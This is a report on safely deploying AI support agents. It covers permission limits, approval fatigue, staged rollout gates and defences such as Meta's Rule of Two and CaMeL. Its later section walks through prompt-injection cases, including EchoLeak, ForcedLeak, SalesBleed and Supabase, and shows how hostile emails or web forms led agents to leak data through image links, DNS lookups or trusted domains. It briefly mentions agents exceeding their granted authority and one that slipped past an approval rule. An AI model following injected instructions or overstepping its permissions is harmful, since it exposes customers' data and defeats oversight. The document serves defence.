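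Models often misjudge what access a task needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises two benchmarks. In AuthBench, leading models withheld access that a task needed while granting access that it did not. In FORTIS, ten models often chose a skill with more privileges than necessary or exceeded the authority of the skill they had. Errors became more common when requests were incomplete or stressed convenience, as customers' messages often do. *FORTIS* (2026) did not instruct the models to prefer the least access when choosing a skill, so clear instructions might improve the results.

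Sometimes a task has more than one minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) checked tasks against the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. For 30 to 33% of tasks on Microsoft's service and 3.2% on Google's, at least two different sets of permissions were each enough for the task, and none of them could be reduced. The support firm could face this choice when a customer asks when the technician will arrive. The model could find out from the customer's account, which also lists past orders, or from the technician's schedule, which also shows other visits. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to decide which information is less harmful to expose. *Incomparable Minima* recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

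It is also hard to tell whether a policy grants only the permissions an agent needs. An attack success rate counts only the attacks that testers tried, so a policy can leave many unused permissions open without raising the rate. *Ajar* (2026) measured these unused permissions on one benchmark and found that neither the attack success rate nor the agent's usefulness predicted them. Progent's 1.0% attack success rate therefore does not prove that its policies granted little more than the agent needed.

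So setting permissions for each task can remove a lot of excess access, even if nobody can prove that the remaining access is the minimum possible. The support firm avoids much of this difficulty because its staff can decide on and test the permissions before any ticket arrives.

### What human approval catches

The firm can require a person's approval for actions that are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to ban. This works best when the action is rare and the reviewer can see what is wrong. In Microsoft's shutdown incident, a reviewer who saw that two of the five safety checks were missing would probably have refused, but the agent used a route that the approval rule did not cover.

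In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had asked for (51%). Only 34% had intervened over a risky or destructive command. Dangerous commands may be rarer, but the answers suggest that human oversight mostly catches work that departs from what the developer wanted.

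The developers reviewed the agents' actions less carefully than the agents' code. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 36% for actions that used the internet or connected tools, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

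Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to check requests less closely, so human approval may be least reliable for the agents that can do the most.

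The survey relied on self-reports and can't show what caused what. A quick approval can also be sensible when an action is familiar and harmless. Support staff may behave differently from developers, though they probably have even less time for each request.

### How routine prompts wear attention down

Reviewers get used to approving requests. According to Anthropic's usage records, users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also found that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each one.

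Some users stop reviewing agents' commands altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. The study includes only cases of damage, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

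Technical limits can reduce the number of permission prompts, because an action that can't reach anything important needs no approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for the company's coding agent. Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but this figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

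A sandbox needs new settings for each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company therefore also offers a mode that approves safer actions automatically, though it acknowledges that any such filter will miss some dangerous actions.

Other ways of reducing approval prompts can weaken control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that an "always allow" button quietly widens an agent's access. SEAgent has such a button, and each use creates a permanent exception. The same paper notes that most products show the reviewer only a raw one-line command, which may reveal little about its effects.

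Better approval prompts would show an action's consequences. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. This is only a correlation, and the researchers leave it to future studies to test whether previews improve decisions.

The support firm can keep approvals rare by relying on the limits in its permission table. If the model made five tool calls on each of the day's 2,000 tickets and every call needed approval, staff would face 10,000 prompts, which would take nearly 28 hours at ten seconds each. If only cancellations needed approval and 3% of tickets asked for one, there would be 60 prompts a day, which would take two hours at two minutes each. Each prompt should show the customer's own words, the visit to be cancelled and the option of moving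 it instead. Approvals are harder to limit for draft replies, because every ticket produces one. Staff can read them all while the model handles a small share of tickets, but at 2,000 a day reply approval would become another routine prompt.

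## Moving from test data to live data in stages

The support firm has tested the model and the scheduling plugin on rewritten tickets and decided which permissions they may have in live use. If it switched them on everywhere at once, any fault the tests missed could affect all 2,000 daily tickets. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and to reduce both after failures. They leave the choice of phases to each organisation.

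### What each stage exposes

The support firm could use six stages:

| Stage | What the components do | What the stage newly exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected data | Answer rewritten tickets, with a simulated calendar | Nothing live, though someone might recognise a customer |
| Shadow run | Answer copies of incoming tickets while staff answer the customers | Real customers' details to the components, and the components to hostile tickets |
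| Read-only live access | Look up live accounts and free appointments | The customer database and the connection to the booking service |
| Drafts for staff | Write replies that staff correct and send | Staff, who may pass a mistake on to a customer |
| Canary release | Send replies and book or move visits on 5% of tickets | Customers and the calendar, before anyone has checked |
| Wider use | Do the same on more tickets | Many customers at once |

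A shadow run feeds live inputs to a new component and records its outputs without using them. Customers never see the results, but the model reads real names, addresses and complaints from the first ticket, so a gap in the sandbox can leak customers' data. Hostile tickets can also reach the model for the first time. If the model is rented, every ticket goes to the vendor as well. The recorded answers contain customer data too, so the firm has to protect them and eventually delete them. The firm should therefore have all its live restrictions working before the shadow run starts.

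The model doesn't need a connection to the customer database at this stage, because the firm's own software can give it the account details that the employee handling the ticket has opened. The booking tool should still connect to the simulated calendar, or the model and the employee might both book the same visit.

According to the engineering blog tianpan.co, when a vendor hosts the model, a shadow run is the only substitute for a staging copy that matches production, because it sends real inputs to the real model. A shadow run needs existing traffic, so it can't test a service that nobody uses yet. The support firm has plenty of traffic and can compare the model's replies with those its employees sent, but it won't learn how customers would react to the model's replies.

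With read-only live access, the model chooses which account to request and the plugin contacts the real booking service, but the firm still doesn't use the answers. Read-only access stops the components from changing records but not from leaking what they read. The booking connection also gives any hostile code in the plugin its first live route out of the sandbox.

When staff start sending the model's drafts, their corrections help show how good the drafts are. A low correction rate could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them closely, so a second employee should check a sample of the replies sent. Staff should receive only as many drafts as they have time to read. At one minute each, 300 drafts a day would take five hours.

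A canary release gives a new version a small share of real work before it takes on the rest. Amazon Web Services' guidance page *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* suggests starting with 5 to 10% of traffic. Software should pick the tickets at random, because if staff pick the easy ones, the firm will learn little about how the new version handles hard ones. The firm can exclude whole types of ticket, such as reports of injuries, but the results then apply only to the types it included.

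As the model's use widens, the firm can gradually lose the ability to manage without it. If an employee needs five minutes to answer a ticket, 2,000 tickets a day take 167 hours of work. A firm that has moved the employees who did this work to other jobs can't easily switch the model off, so it should keep enough of them available until the model has a long track record.

### What each promotion gate requires

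The firm should set the limits for each gate before it sees any results. The numbers below are suggestions for this firm and do not come from a standard. A serious failure here is one that harms a customer or exposes a customer's data.

| Gate into | Evidence required first | Who decides | What sends the component back later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | 1,000 random test tickets with no serious failure, and a fresh check that the network blocks work | Head of support and security lead | Customer data in outgoing traffic, or an attempt to reach a forbidden address |
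| Read-only live access | 300 shadow answers at least as accurate as the staff's replies | Head of support and security lead | A request for another customer's account |
| Drafts for staff | 1,000 live lookups, all for the right customer | Head of support | Too many corrections, or signs that staff send drafts unread |
| Canary release | 1,000 drafts within the limit for corrections, and a successful rehearsal of returning to the old version | Head of support and security lead | One serious failure, or more minor errors than staff make |
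| Wider use | 3,000 canary tickets with no serious failure, all checked by staff | Managing director | One serious failure, or a rising error rate |

Aurelius and Vitruvius (2026) argue in *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* that business owners, not developers, must decide what an agent may do alone. They warn that agents end up with full autonomy by default if no one makes that decision. In the support firm, the developers would supply the evidence, and the head of support, who is responsible for the customers, would judge it.

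A person should decide whether an untrusted component gains access, because automatic measurements cover only the failures that somebody thought to measure. AWS instead recommends automated promotion gates, which may suit a company that makes small daily changes to its own agent. Software can safely remove access without a person's approval, since a false alarm causes only some delay. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

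A second Amazon page, *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, warns that limits can be loose enough to let faulty versions through or tight enough to block useful changes. It suggests starting from the agent's current performance and tightening the limits as its record improves. A new model has no record, so the support firm should first measure its employees' error rate. If they get 2% of replies wrong, a limit of 0.5% could keep out a model that gets only 1% wrong.

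How far back a component goes after a problem should depend on the cause. If it misreads a date, the firm might correct the prompt, rerun the test tickets and repeat the stage. If it tries to reach a forbidden address, all its earlier results are in doubt, so it should return to disconnected data, or to quarantine if the plugin's code may be responsible.

### How long the canary release should last

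A canary release that handles 5% of the firm's 2,000 daily tickets covers 100 tickets a day. By the rule of three, the firm needs 300 tickets, or about 3 days, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that affects 1% of tickets. For a failure that affects 0.1%, it needs 3,000 tickets, or about 30 days.

A larger share of tickets would produce the same evidence sooner, but a fault would affect more customers before anyone noticed. If staff took a day to discover a 1% failure rate, the failures would affect about one customer at 5% of tickets and 20 at full volume.

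A three-day canary release from Tuesday to Thursday would also miss the firm's weekend emergencies, so even one meant to catch only common failures should last at least a full week.

These calculations count all tickets, but some actions occur on only a few of them. If 3% of tickets ask for a cancellation, the canary release includes three a day and would take 100 days to reach 300. A month of good replies is therefore weak evidence about cancellations.

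Staff also have to look for the failures. Reading 100 replies at one minute each takes an hour and 40 minutes, so they can check every reply during the canary release but not at full volume.

### Irreversible actions

A canary release detects failures only after they happen. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the firm should expect about three failures in 30 days. The firm can apologise for a rude reply or move a visit back to the right day, but it may never recover a refund paid to a thief. Even 3,000 tickets without a failure would not rule out two failures a day at full volume. An attacker might also wait to act until the model handles most of the tickets.

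The model should not take irreversible actions without a person's approval, however many tickets it has handled without error. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to rate each action by its likely harm and by whether they can reverse it. It recommends that a person approve actions where a mistake would be serious, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, and review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead.

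Sending a reply is also irreversible, so during the canary release the support firm should let the model send replies only on subjects where a mistake would probably cause no more than inconvenience, such as appointment times. Staff should keep sending any advice about gas, electricity or injuries. The model is unlikely to disclose another customer's details, because each ticket has its own sandbox and gives access to only one account.

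### Approving the whole combination

The firm should approve the model version, the prompt, the plugins and the permissions as one unit, because some faults appear only when particular versions run together. For example, an update might make the plugin list free appointments in universal time instead of local time. Separate tests of the plugin and the model would find nothing wrong, because the plugin works as documented and the model copies the times correctly. But if the prompt still includes an instruction to offer the times unchanged, every customer in a British summer would expect the technician an hour too early.

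tianpan.co's *The Rollback That Couldn't* (2026) describes a similar fault in agents that store memories. Engineers restore an old prompt, but the memory still contains notes that rely on conventions from the newer one. The agent then behaves in ways that nobody tested, without producing an error message. The teams responsible for the prompt, the tools and the memory each check their own part and find it healthy. The support firm avoids most of this risk by discarding the sandbox after every ticket.

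The number of combinations grows quickly. Two model versions, three prompts, two plugin versions and two sets of permissions make 24 combinations, and testing one gives little evidence of how the other 23 will behave. Microsoft therefore recommends testing the entire system, including the parts that don't use AI, whenever something changes. The support firm can give each approved combination a release number and list its exact contents in the registry.

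### Updates and rollback

Any change to the combination creates a new release, even if the change is one sentence in the prompt. AWS lists skipping tests for prompt changes, on the grounds that no code has changed, as a common mistake. The firm still doesn't have to spend months on every edit:

- A new model version should start again with disconnected data. The shadow run may go faster this time, because staff can compare the new version with the old one.
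- A changed prompt or plugin needs the full set of test tickets and a new canary release. A new plugin version has to pass through quarantine first.
- A new permission needs its own gate, even if the model has worked well without it.
- The firm can withdraw a permission immediately and then test whether the model can still do its job.

If a release goes wrong, the firm needs to roll back to an older one. AWS recommends choosing a version that the team has deliberately marked as good, rather than the most recent one, which may be only an hour old. It also recommends automating the rollback, completing it in less than five minutes and rehearsing it every quarter.

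An old release may contain a security flaw that the update fixed, or its plugin may no longer work with the vendor's booking service. A rehearsal would reveal the incompatibility, but somebody has to check for the security flaw. Rollback also doesn't correct bookings the components have already made, so the firm needs a separate way to do that.

Hosted models are harder to keep unchanged. According to the blog tianpan.co, a model's name may be an alias that the vendor can point to a different model at any time. The firm's staging and production systems could then use the same name but receive different models. Requesting a dated version prevents this until the vendor retires that version, sometimes with as little as two weeks' notice. The blog cites no specific incidents, so it doesn't show how often this causes harm.

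Two weeks would be too short for the support firm to follow its own rules. A canary release of 100 tickets a day would cover 1,400 tickets in that time, enough to rule out only failure rates above about 0.2%. To reach 3,000, the firm would have to send about 11% of its tickets to the new version from the first day and skip every earlier stage. The firm should therefore start testing a replacement before the vendor announces a retirement date.

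If the vendor offers no fixed version, the model can change without anyone noticing, which can make the evidence from a gate worthless. A month-long canary release, for example, might cover two different models. The firm could keep such a model at the drafts stage, where staff read every reply before it goes out.

### What the guidance says about results

The guidance pages cited here recommend staged release but do not report how many faults each stage caught. AWS says that teams with tested rollback recover in minutes while others take hours, but it gives no data, and it sells the tools it recommends.

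Microsoft's account of its year with Azure SRE Agent comes closest to a documented case of widening access in stages, but it includes no failure rates by stage. It is therefore weak evidence for any particular limit, including 5% of tickets or 30 days. The firm should record what it finds at each stage and use those findings to adjust its limits.

### What a reviewer should be able to inspect

Someone who did not build the system should be able to check each promotion decision. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, from an open community of security specialists, calls for visibility into what agents are, what they can access, what they did and why. For the support firm, the reviewer would need:

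- the release record, with the exact model version, prompt, plugins and permissions
- the limits for each gate, with proof that the firm set them before the tests
- all the test results, including failures and abandoned runs
- logs of every tool call, every refusal and every approval, in a form that people can read
- the date and duration of the last rollback rehearsal
- a list of exceptions, with the name of the person who allowed each one

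The reviewer should choose a few live tickets and follow each one from the customer's message to the final booking. If the developers chose the sample, they could leave out the awkward cases. The logs also have to come from outside the sandbox, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no permission to write to them.

The reason for an action is the least reliable of the things OWASP wants to make visible. A record of tool calls shows what happened, but the model's explanation may be wrong, as it was in the Mythos 5 incident.

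### What the standards require

The European standard on AI security, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It distinguishes developers, who create or adapt a system, from operators, who run it. The support firm is probably both, since it adds its own prompt and tools to somebody else's model and runs the result.

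| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Rerun evaluations on released models before using them, and test the system before deployment | Use independent security testers |
| Versions | Keep AI assets under version control | Log changes to prompts, and retest after major updates as if the model were new |
| Recovery | Create, test and maintain a recovery plan | Make sure that a known good state can be restored |
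| Records | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour |
| Users | Tell them how the system uses their data, and warn them before a model update | Support them during and after a security incident |

The ETSI standard has no provision on staged release, so a firm could meet every requirement in the table and still move from testing to full use in one day. The standard does require operators to justify in writing any use of a poorly documented model and to share that justification with users, which could apply to the support firm's downloaded model.

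The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. It renamed the project on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists single agents and groups of agents among the planned subjects, but lists no overlay text for either.

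The latest text in NIST's overlay series is a January outline for predictive AI, which covers uses such as forecasting equipment failures or screening job applicants. NIST (2026) warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, and expects organisations to deploy only models that meet quality measures set in advance. Both points fit the support firm's gates, although NIST did not write them for agents. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, and does not require organisations to use the overlays.

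Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes the maturity model for AI agents that OWASP published in June. An organisation places each agent on a scale of six types, from unapproved tools to agents built in-house, and rates its own oversight at one of four levels. At the second-highest level, a named person is responsible, people approve high-impact decisions, and monitoring is periodic. The highest level adds continuous monitoring and a way to pause the agent immediately.

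When oversight is too weak for an agent, OWASP recommends either improving the controls or reducing the agent's autonomy. The support firm could make the same choice at each gate. If it can't watch the canary release every day, it should keep the model at the drafts stage until it can.

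## How permitted tools can defeat containment

The limits described so far stop a component from exceeding its access, but they do little about harm done within that access. Suppose the support firm's model reads a customer's ticket, opens that customer's account and replies. The sandbox, the proxy and the permission table all allow these steps. If a thief sent the ticket using the customer's stolen login, the same steps give the thief the customer's details, and the logs show no violation.

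A leak of this kind usually needs an agent that reads text from a possibly hostile stranger, can see private data, and can send data out or write it where an outsider can read it. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, calls this combination a "lethal trifecta". Useful agents often have all three abilities, because people want them to read incoming messages, look up records and reply.

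Christodorescu and colleagues sorted 11 attacks on real agent products by the security principle each one violated. Most violated secure information flow, the principle that data should reach only those entitled to it. Fewer violated least privilege, so trimming permissions one at a time would probably leave many such attacks possible.

### Leaks through approved channels

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In 2025, the company Aim Security showed that a single email from outside could make Copilot leak this data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how Copilot's permissions combined to allow the leak. Copilot could read email from strangers as well as any file that the employee could open. It had no tool for sending email, but the application that displayed its answers loaded pictures automatically. Loading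 a picture sends its full address to a server, and that address can contain other text. Private data could therefore leave in a picture's address when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, without clicking on anything.

Microsoft's three defences all failed. A classifier that looked for hostile instructions missed an email that resembled normal business correspondence. A filter that removed outside links from answers missed some ways of writing them. The application loaded pictures only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses on request. That service acted as a confused deputy. Like the package service in OpenAI's test environment, it had access that the software calling it lacked. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything.

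Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies build agents that work with customer records. Many of these companies also have a public web form for sales enquiries, which adds whatever a visitor types to the same records. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes ForcedLeak, an attack in which researchers at Noma Security submitted instructions through such a form. When an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent collected email addresses from the records and included them in a request to an outside server. An attacker could have received the data by registering an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted.

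Salesforce recovered the domain and, according to The Hacker News (2025), began blocking agents from sending output to addresses outside its trusted list. This change came six weeks after Noma's report, according to the dates in ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*.

A year later, Zenity Labs researchers got in through the same kind of form in a demonstration called SalesBleed, which Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. The agent retrieved company names and the sizes of sales deals, and the data leaked out through DNS lookups, bypassing the trusted-address control that Salesforce had strengthened after ForcedLeak. The researchers asked for only a few fields, but the agent's query tool could also reach contacts and other account data. Between these two disclosures,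 in April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) recorded further leaks through public forms in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both companies released patches.

Supabase hosts databases, and its tool server lets a coding agent query them. Willison describes a demonstration by researchers at General Analysis in which a developer asks the agent to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains an attacker's instructions. The agent's database role is exempt from the rules on which records each user may see, so it follows the instructions, reads private records and copies them into a text field that the attacker can see. A list of permitted network addresses would not prevent this, because the data leaves through the company's own application and the agent never connects to an attacker's server.

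Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) denies that the tool server bypasses those rules, but acknowledges that it ran with higher privileges in this case. The private records were exposed either way. Supabase offers a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from copying records into the ticket. It also added warnings around query results, telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and found that these reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice is "Never connect AI agents directly to production data."

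| Case | Source of hostile text | Private data in reach | Way out | Report to repair | Evidence of victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | An employee's email and files | Picture loaded through an approved Microsoft service | January to May 2025 | Microsoft found none |
| ForcedLeak | Public web form | Customer records | Request to an expired but trusted domain | 28 July to 8 September 2025 | None in SecurityWeek's account |
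| Supabase | Support ticket | The project's database | Text written back to the ticket | No single repair | No customer leak reported by September 2025 |
| SalesBleed | Public web form | Customer records | DNS lookup | June to 18 August 2026 | None in Poireault's account |

These were all demonstrations by researchers. Noma sells security for AI agents and benefits from alarming findings, but Salesforce changed the product in response to its report. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because a leak through an approved channel looks like normal traffic. In EchoLeak, the hostile email also kept Copilot from mentioning it as a source. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools to target agents this way, which is evidence of intent but not of successful thefts.

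The repairs blocked specific leak routes but left the combination of permissions largely intact. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new ways to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, again starting with an email. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image URL, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft's documentation described a sandbox that blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft had patched all three routes by 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

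### Permissions that are safe apart and unsafe together

The three abilities don't have to belong to the same agent. Suppose the support firm adds a billing agent. The support model reads strangers' tickets and writes notes on their accounts, but can't issue refunds. The billing agent issues refunds based on those notes and never sees a ticket. Someone who reviewed each agent's permissions separately might approve both. But a hostile ticket could lead the support model to write a false note, and the billing agent could pay out because the note came from inside the firm.

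Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is still necessary but misses such cases. A review should also ask what an agent could bring about through the other agents it can influence. Parisel's method begins by arranging the organisation's resources in a tree, with the whole organisation at the top, departments below it and individual systems further down. The distance between two different resources u and v is

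d(u, v) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the lowest part of the tree that contains both resources. It is 0 if they share only the organisation and 1 if they are in the same department. F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources.

Next, the reviewer draws an arrow from one agent to another if two conditions hold:

- The first agent can write something that the second reads, or the two can exchange messages.
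- The largest distance between what the first can write and what the second can read is at least θ, a threshold that the organisation chooses. If the agents can exchange messages, the comparison covers everything either of them can do.

Parisel counts any message channel as two-way, because an agent that only receives tasks can still send back text that influences the agent that assigned them. Finally, the reviewer adds an agent's own permissions to those of every agent that can be reached from it by following the arrows. Parisel calls the result the agent's effective autonomy.

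In the support firm, account notes belong to the support department and payment records to finance. The only unit they share is the whole firm, so D is 0. If F is 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/2, or 0.875. Two equally sensitive systems within the support department would be 1.75 × 1/8 apart, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would draw an arrow from the support model to the billing agent but ignore a similar link within the support department. The support model's effective autonomy would then include refunds, even though the firm had withheld the refund tool.

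Under Parisel's definition, a system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance, somebody has authorised every arrow, and no two agents form a forbidden combination. One forbidden combination arises when an agent that asks for access can influence the agent that grants it. In Parisel's example, one agent writes the evidence for a review, and another reads it and decides whether to release something to the first. The system fails the definition because of this combination, even though each agent stays within its individual limits.

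The support firm could create the same problem by automating approval of access to a relative's account. A supervisor now checks that the relative agrees. If an approval agent relied on the support model's summary instead, a persuasive ticket could influence both the request and the decision to approve it.

Parisel illustrates the method with an invented company and doesn't test it in a real one. The method is meant to find arrangements that deserve a closer look, so an arrow means that influence is possible, whether or not data has ever flowed that way. It doesn't account for timing or the order of events, and it treats reading a record and deleting it as zero distance apart. It also depends on the organisation describing its systems correctly. The support firm could probably draw the diagram by hand, since its five agents form only 20 ordered pairs, but a systematic method becomes much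 more useful with 50 agents, which form 2,450.

### Shared platforms and memory

Agents can also influence one another through the platform that runs them. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that researchers needed only one edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's AI platform. One compromised agent could then take over all the others in the same project. Separate permissions for each agent offer little protection if one agent can change the others.

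Memory lets hostile text outlast the conversation that introduced it. If an agent saves a stranger's instruction as a note, it may follow that instruction weeks later while working for someone else. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, a set of Copilot flaws that researchers at the security company Varonis disclosed in August 2026. In a demonstration, the researchers used poisoned memory to get around Copilot's safeguards. Microsoft has since fixed the flaws. A month earlier, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days, one of them through poisoned memory.

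The support firm discards its sandbox after every ticket, which removes the agent's own memory. But account notes survive, and they can act as memory if a later run of the model reads them. The firm should treat any note that the model wrote after reading a ticket as if the customer had written it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

One response is to stop an agent from having all three abilities at once. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises developers to allow no more than two of these properties in a session:

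- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task requires all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer needs some other reliable check on them.

Meta gives the example of an assistant that manages a user's email. A spam message could tell it to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The developer could keep out untrusted input by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or remove its access to private data by running it in a test environment that has none. The developer could also restrict the assistant's outgoing email by allowing it to write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft.

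The rule is easy to apply during a design review and doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But reviewers can easily miscount the properties. ForcedLeak's hostile text was stored in the company's own customer records, so a reviewer who considered only its location might have trusted it. Data could leave Copilot when it displayed images, a feature that doesn't appear on a list of the model's tools. Memory can also cause a miscount, because text from one session can return in the next.

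An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads hostile text and can cancel appointments could leave a customer without heating, even if it has no access to private data. The appointment calendar may count as one of Meta's "sensitive systems", but somebody has to classify it as one. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes or protect a user who approves a warning without reading it.

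An agent's permissions can change during a session. For example, it could browse the internet first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. Any hostile text it read online would still be in its context, but it could no longer send private data out. It could still change an internal record, so the new permissions must restrict those changes too.

### Designs that separate instructions from data

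Another response is to change the agent so that outside text can't determine its actions. The simplest way is to label that text and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. Reddy and Gujral argue that strictly separating trusted from untrusted text could have blocked EchoLeak, and suggest labels as one way to do this. Supabase's experience with warnings suggests that labels alone are too weak, because they only work if the model follows them. Christodorescu and colleagues note more generally that if a check works 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%.

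Stronger designs use ordinary software to enforce the separation. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with serious consequences. The paper describes six ways to build such agents, each of which gives up some flexibility.

| Pattern | How it works | What the support firm would give up |
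|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Replies that use what a lookup found |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads outside text | New steps in response to that text |
| Map-reduce | Separate model calls read each outside text and return a restricted answer, which the system then combines | Detail that doesn't fit the restricted answer |
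| Dual model | One model uses tools without reading outside text, while another reads the text without tools | Tool choices that depend on understanding the text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the task, and software runs it | Steps that the program's author didn't foresee |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the original request once the model has turned it into a query | Answers that draw on the customer's own wording |

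A fixed plan doesn't make the content safe. If the plan is to read a ticket and email a summary to a manager, hostile text in the ticket can't add a recipient, but it can still make the summary false. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building agents for specific tasks, as the support firm is doing.

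### How CaMeL works and what it costs

CaMeL combines several of these ideas. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose that an employee of the support firm asks an agent to send a customer the manual that she requested in her last ticket:

1. A model with authority to plan sees the employee's request but not the ticket. It writes a short program to fetch the ticket, find the name of the manual, fetch that document and send it to the customer's address on file.
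2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs the name of the manual, the interpreter gives the ticket to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value of the requested kind.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Anything calculated from that value inherits the record.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the firm's security policy. If the call would break the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the employee.

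In CaMeL, a hostile ticket can't add a step because the program already exists when the second model reads the ticket. The ticket could make that model return the name of a confidential document, but the policy would stop the interpreter from sending the document to a customer. Permission checks on individual calls could miss this leak, since fetching a document and emailing the customer are both allowed. CaMeL could still send the wrong public manual, because that breaks no policy.

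When Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, it completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The guarantees cover how instructions and data move through the program, but not whether the organisation has chosen the right policies or whether the agent's answers are true.

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that frequent approval requests could wear down users' attention. Unusual tasks are likely to produce more requests, so the burden on users may be greater in a busy office than on a benchmark.

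Christodorescu and colleagues also point out that designs like CaMeL assume the agent's tools have clear meanings, such as "send this document". Many browser agents have only clicks and keystrokes, which give a policy little information about what the agent is doing. Agents also sometimes need to change their plans after reading something. In one of the paper's examples, an agent summarising a software issue finds that it depends on a second issue and decides to summarise both. A program written in advance would have to anticipate that step. CaMeL may therefore lose more than seven points on benchmarks such as AgentDyn, which require such changes.

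Supabase recommends that companies running both the model and the tools strongly consider CaMeL. But CaMeL, like Progent, assumes the request is honest. If the planning model read the support firm's tickets, hostile customers could influence the program it writes. Staff could instead write one fixed program for each type of ticket and have a model without tools extract details such as the preferred day. That would keep much of CaMeL's protection, but a person would have to handle tickets that fit none of the programs.

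### Which permission the ticket assistant should lose

The ticket assistant has all three of Meta's properties. It reads strangers' tickets, looks up accounts, and can write replies and change bookings. While staff approve every reply, a person checks it before any account data reaches the customer. At that stage, bookings still use the simulated calendar, so the model can't change a real visit.

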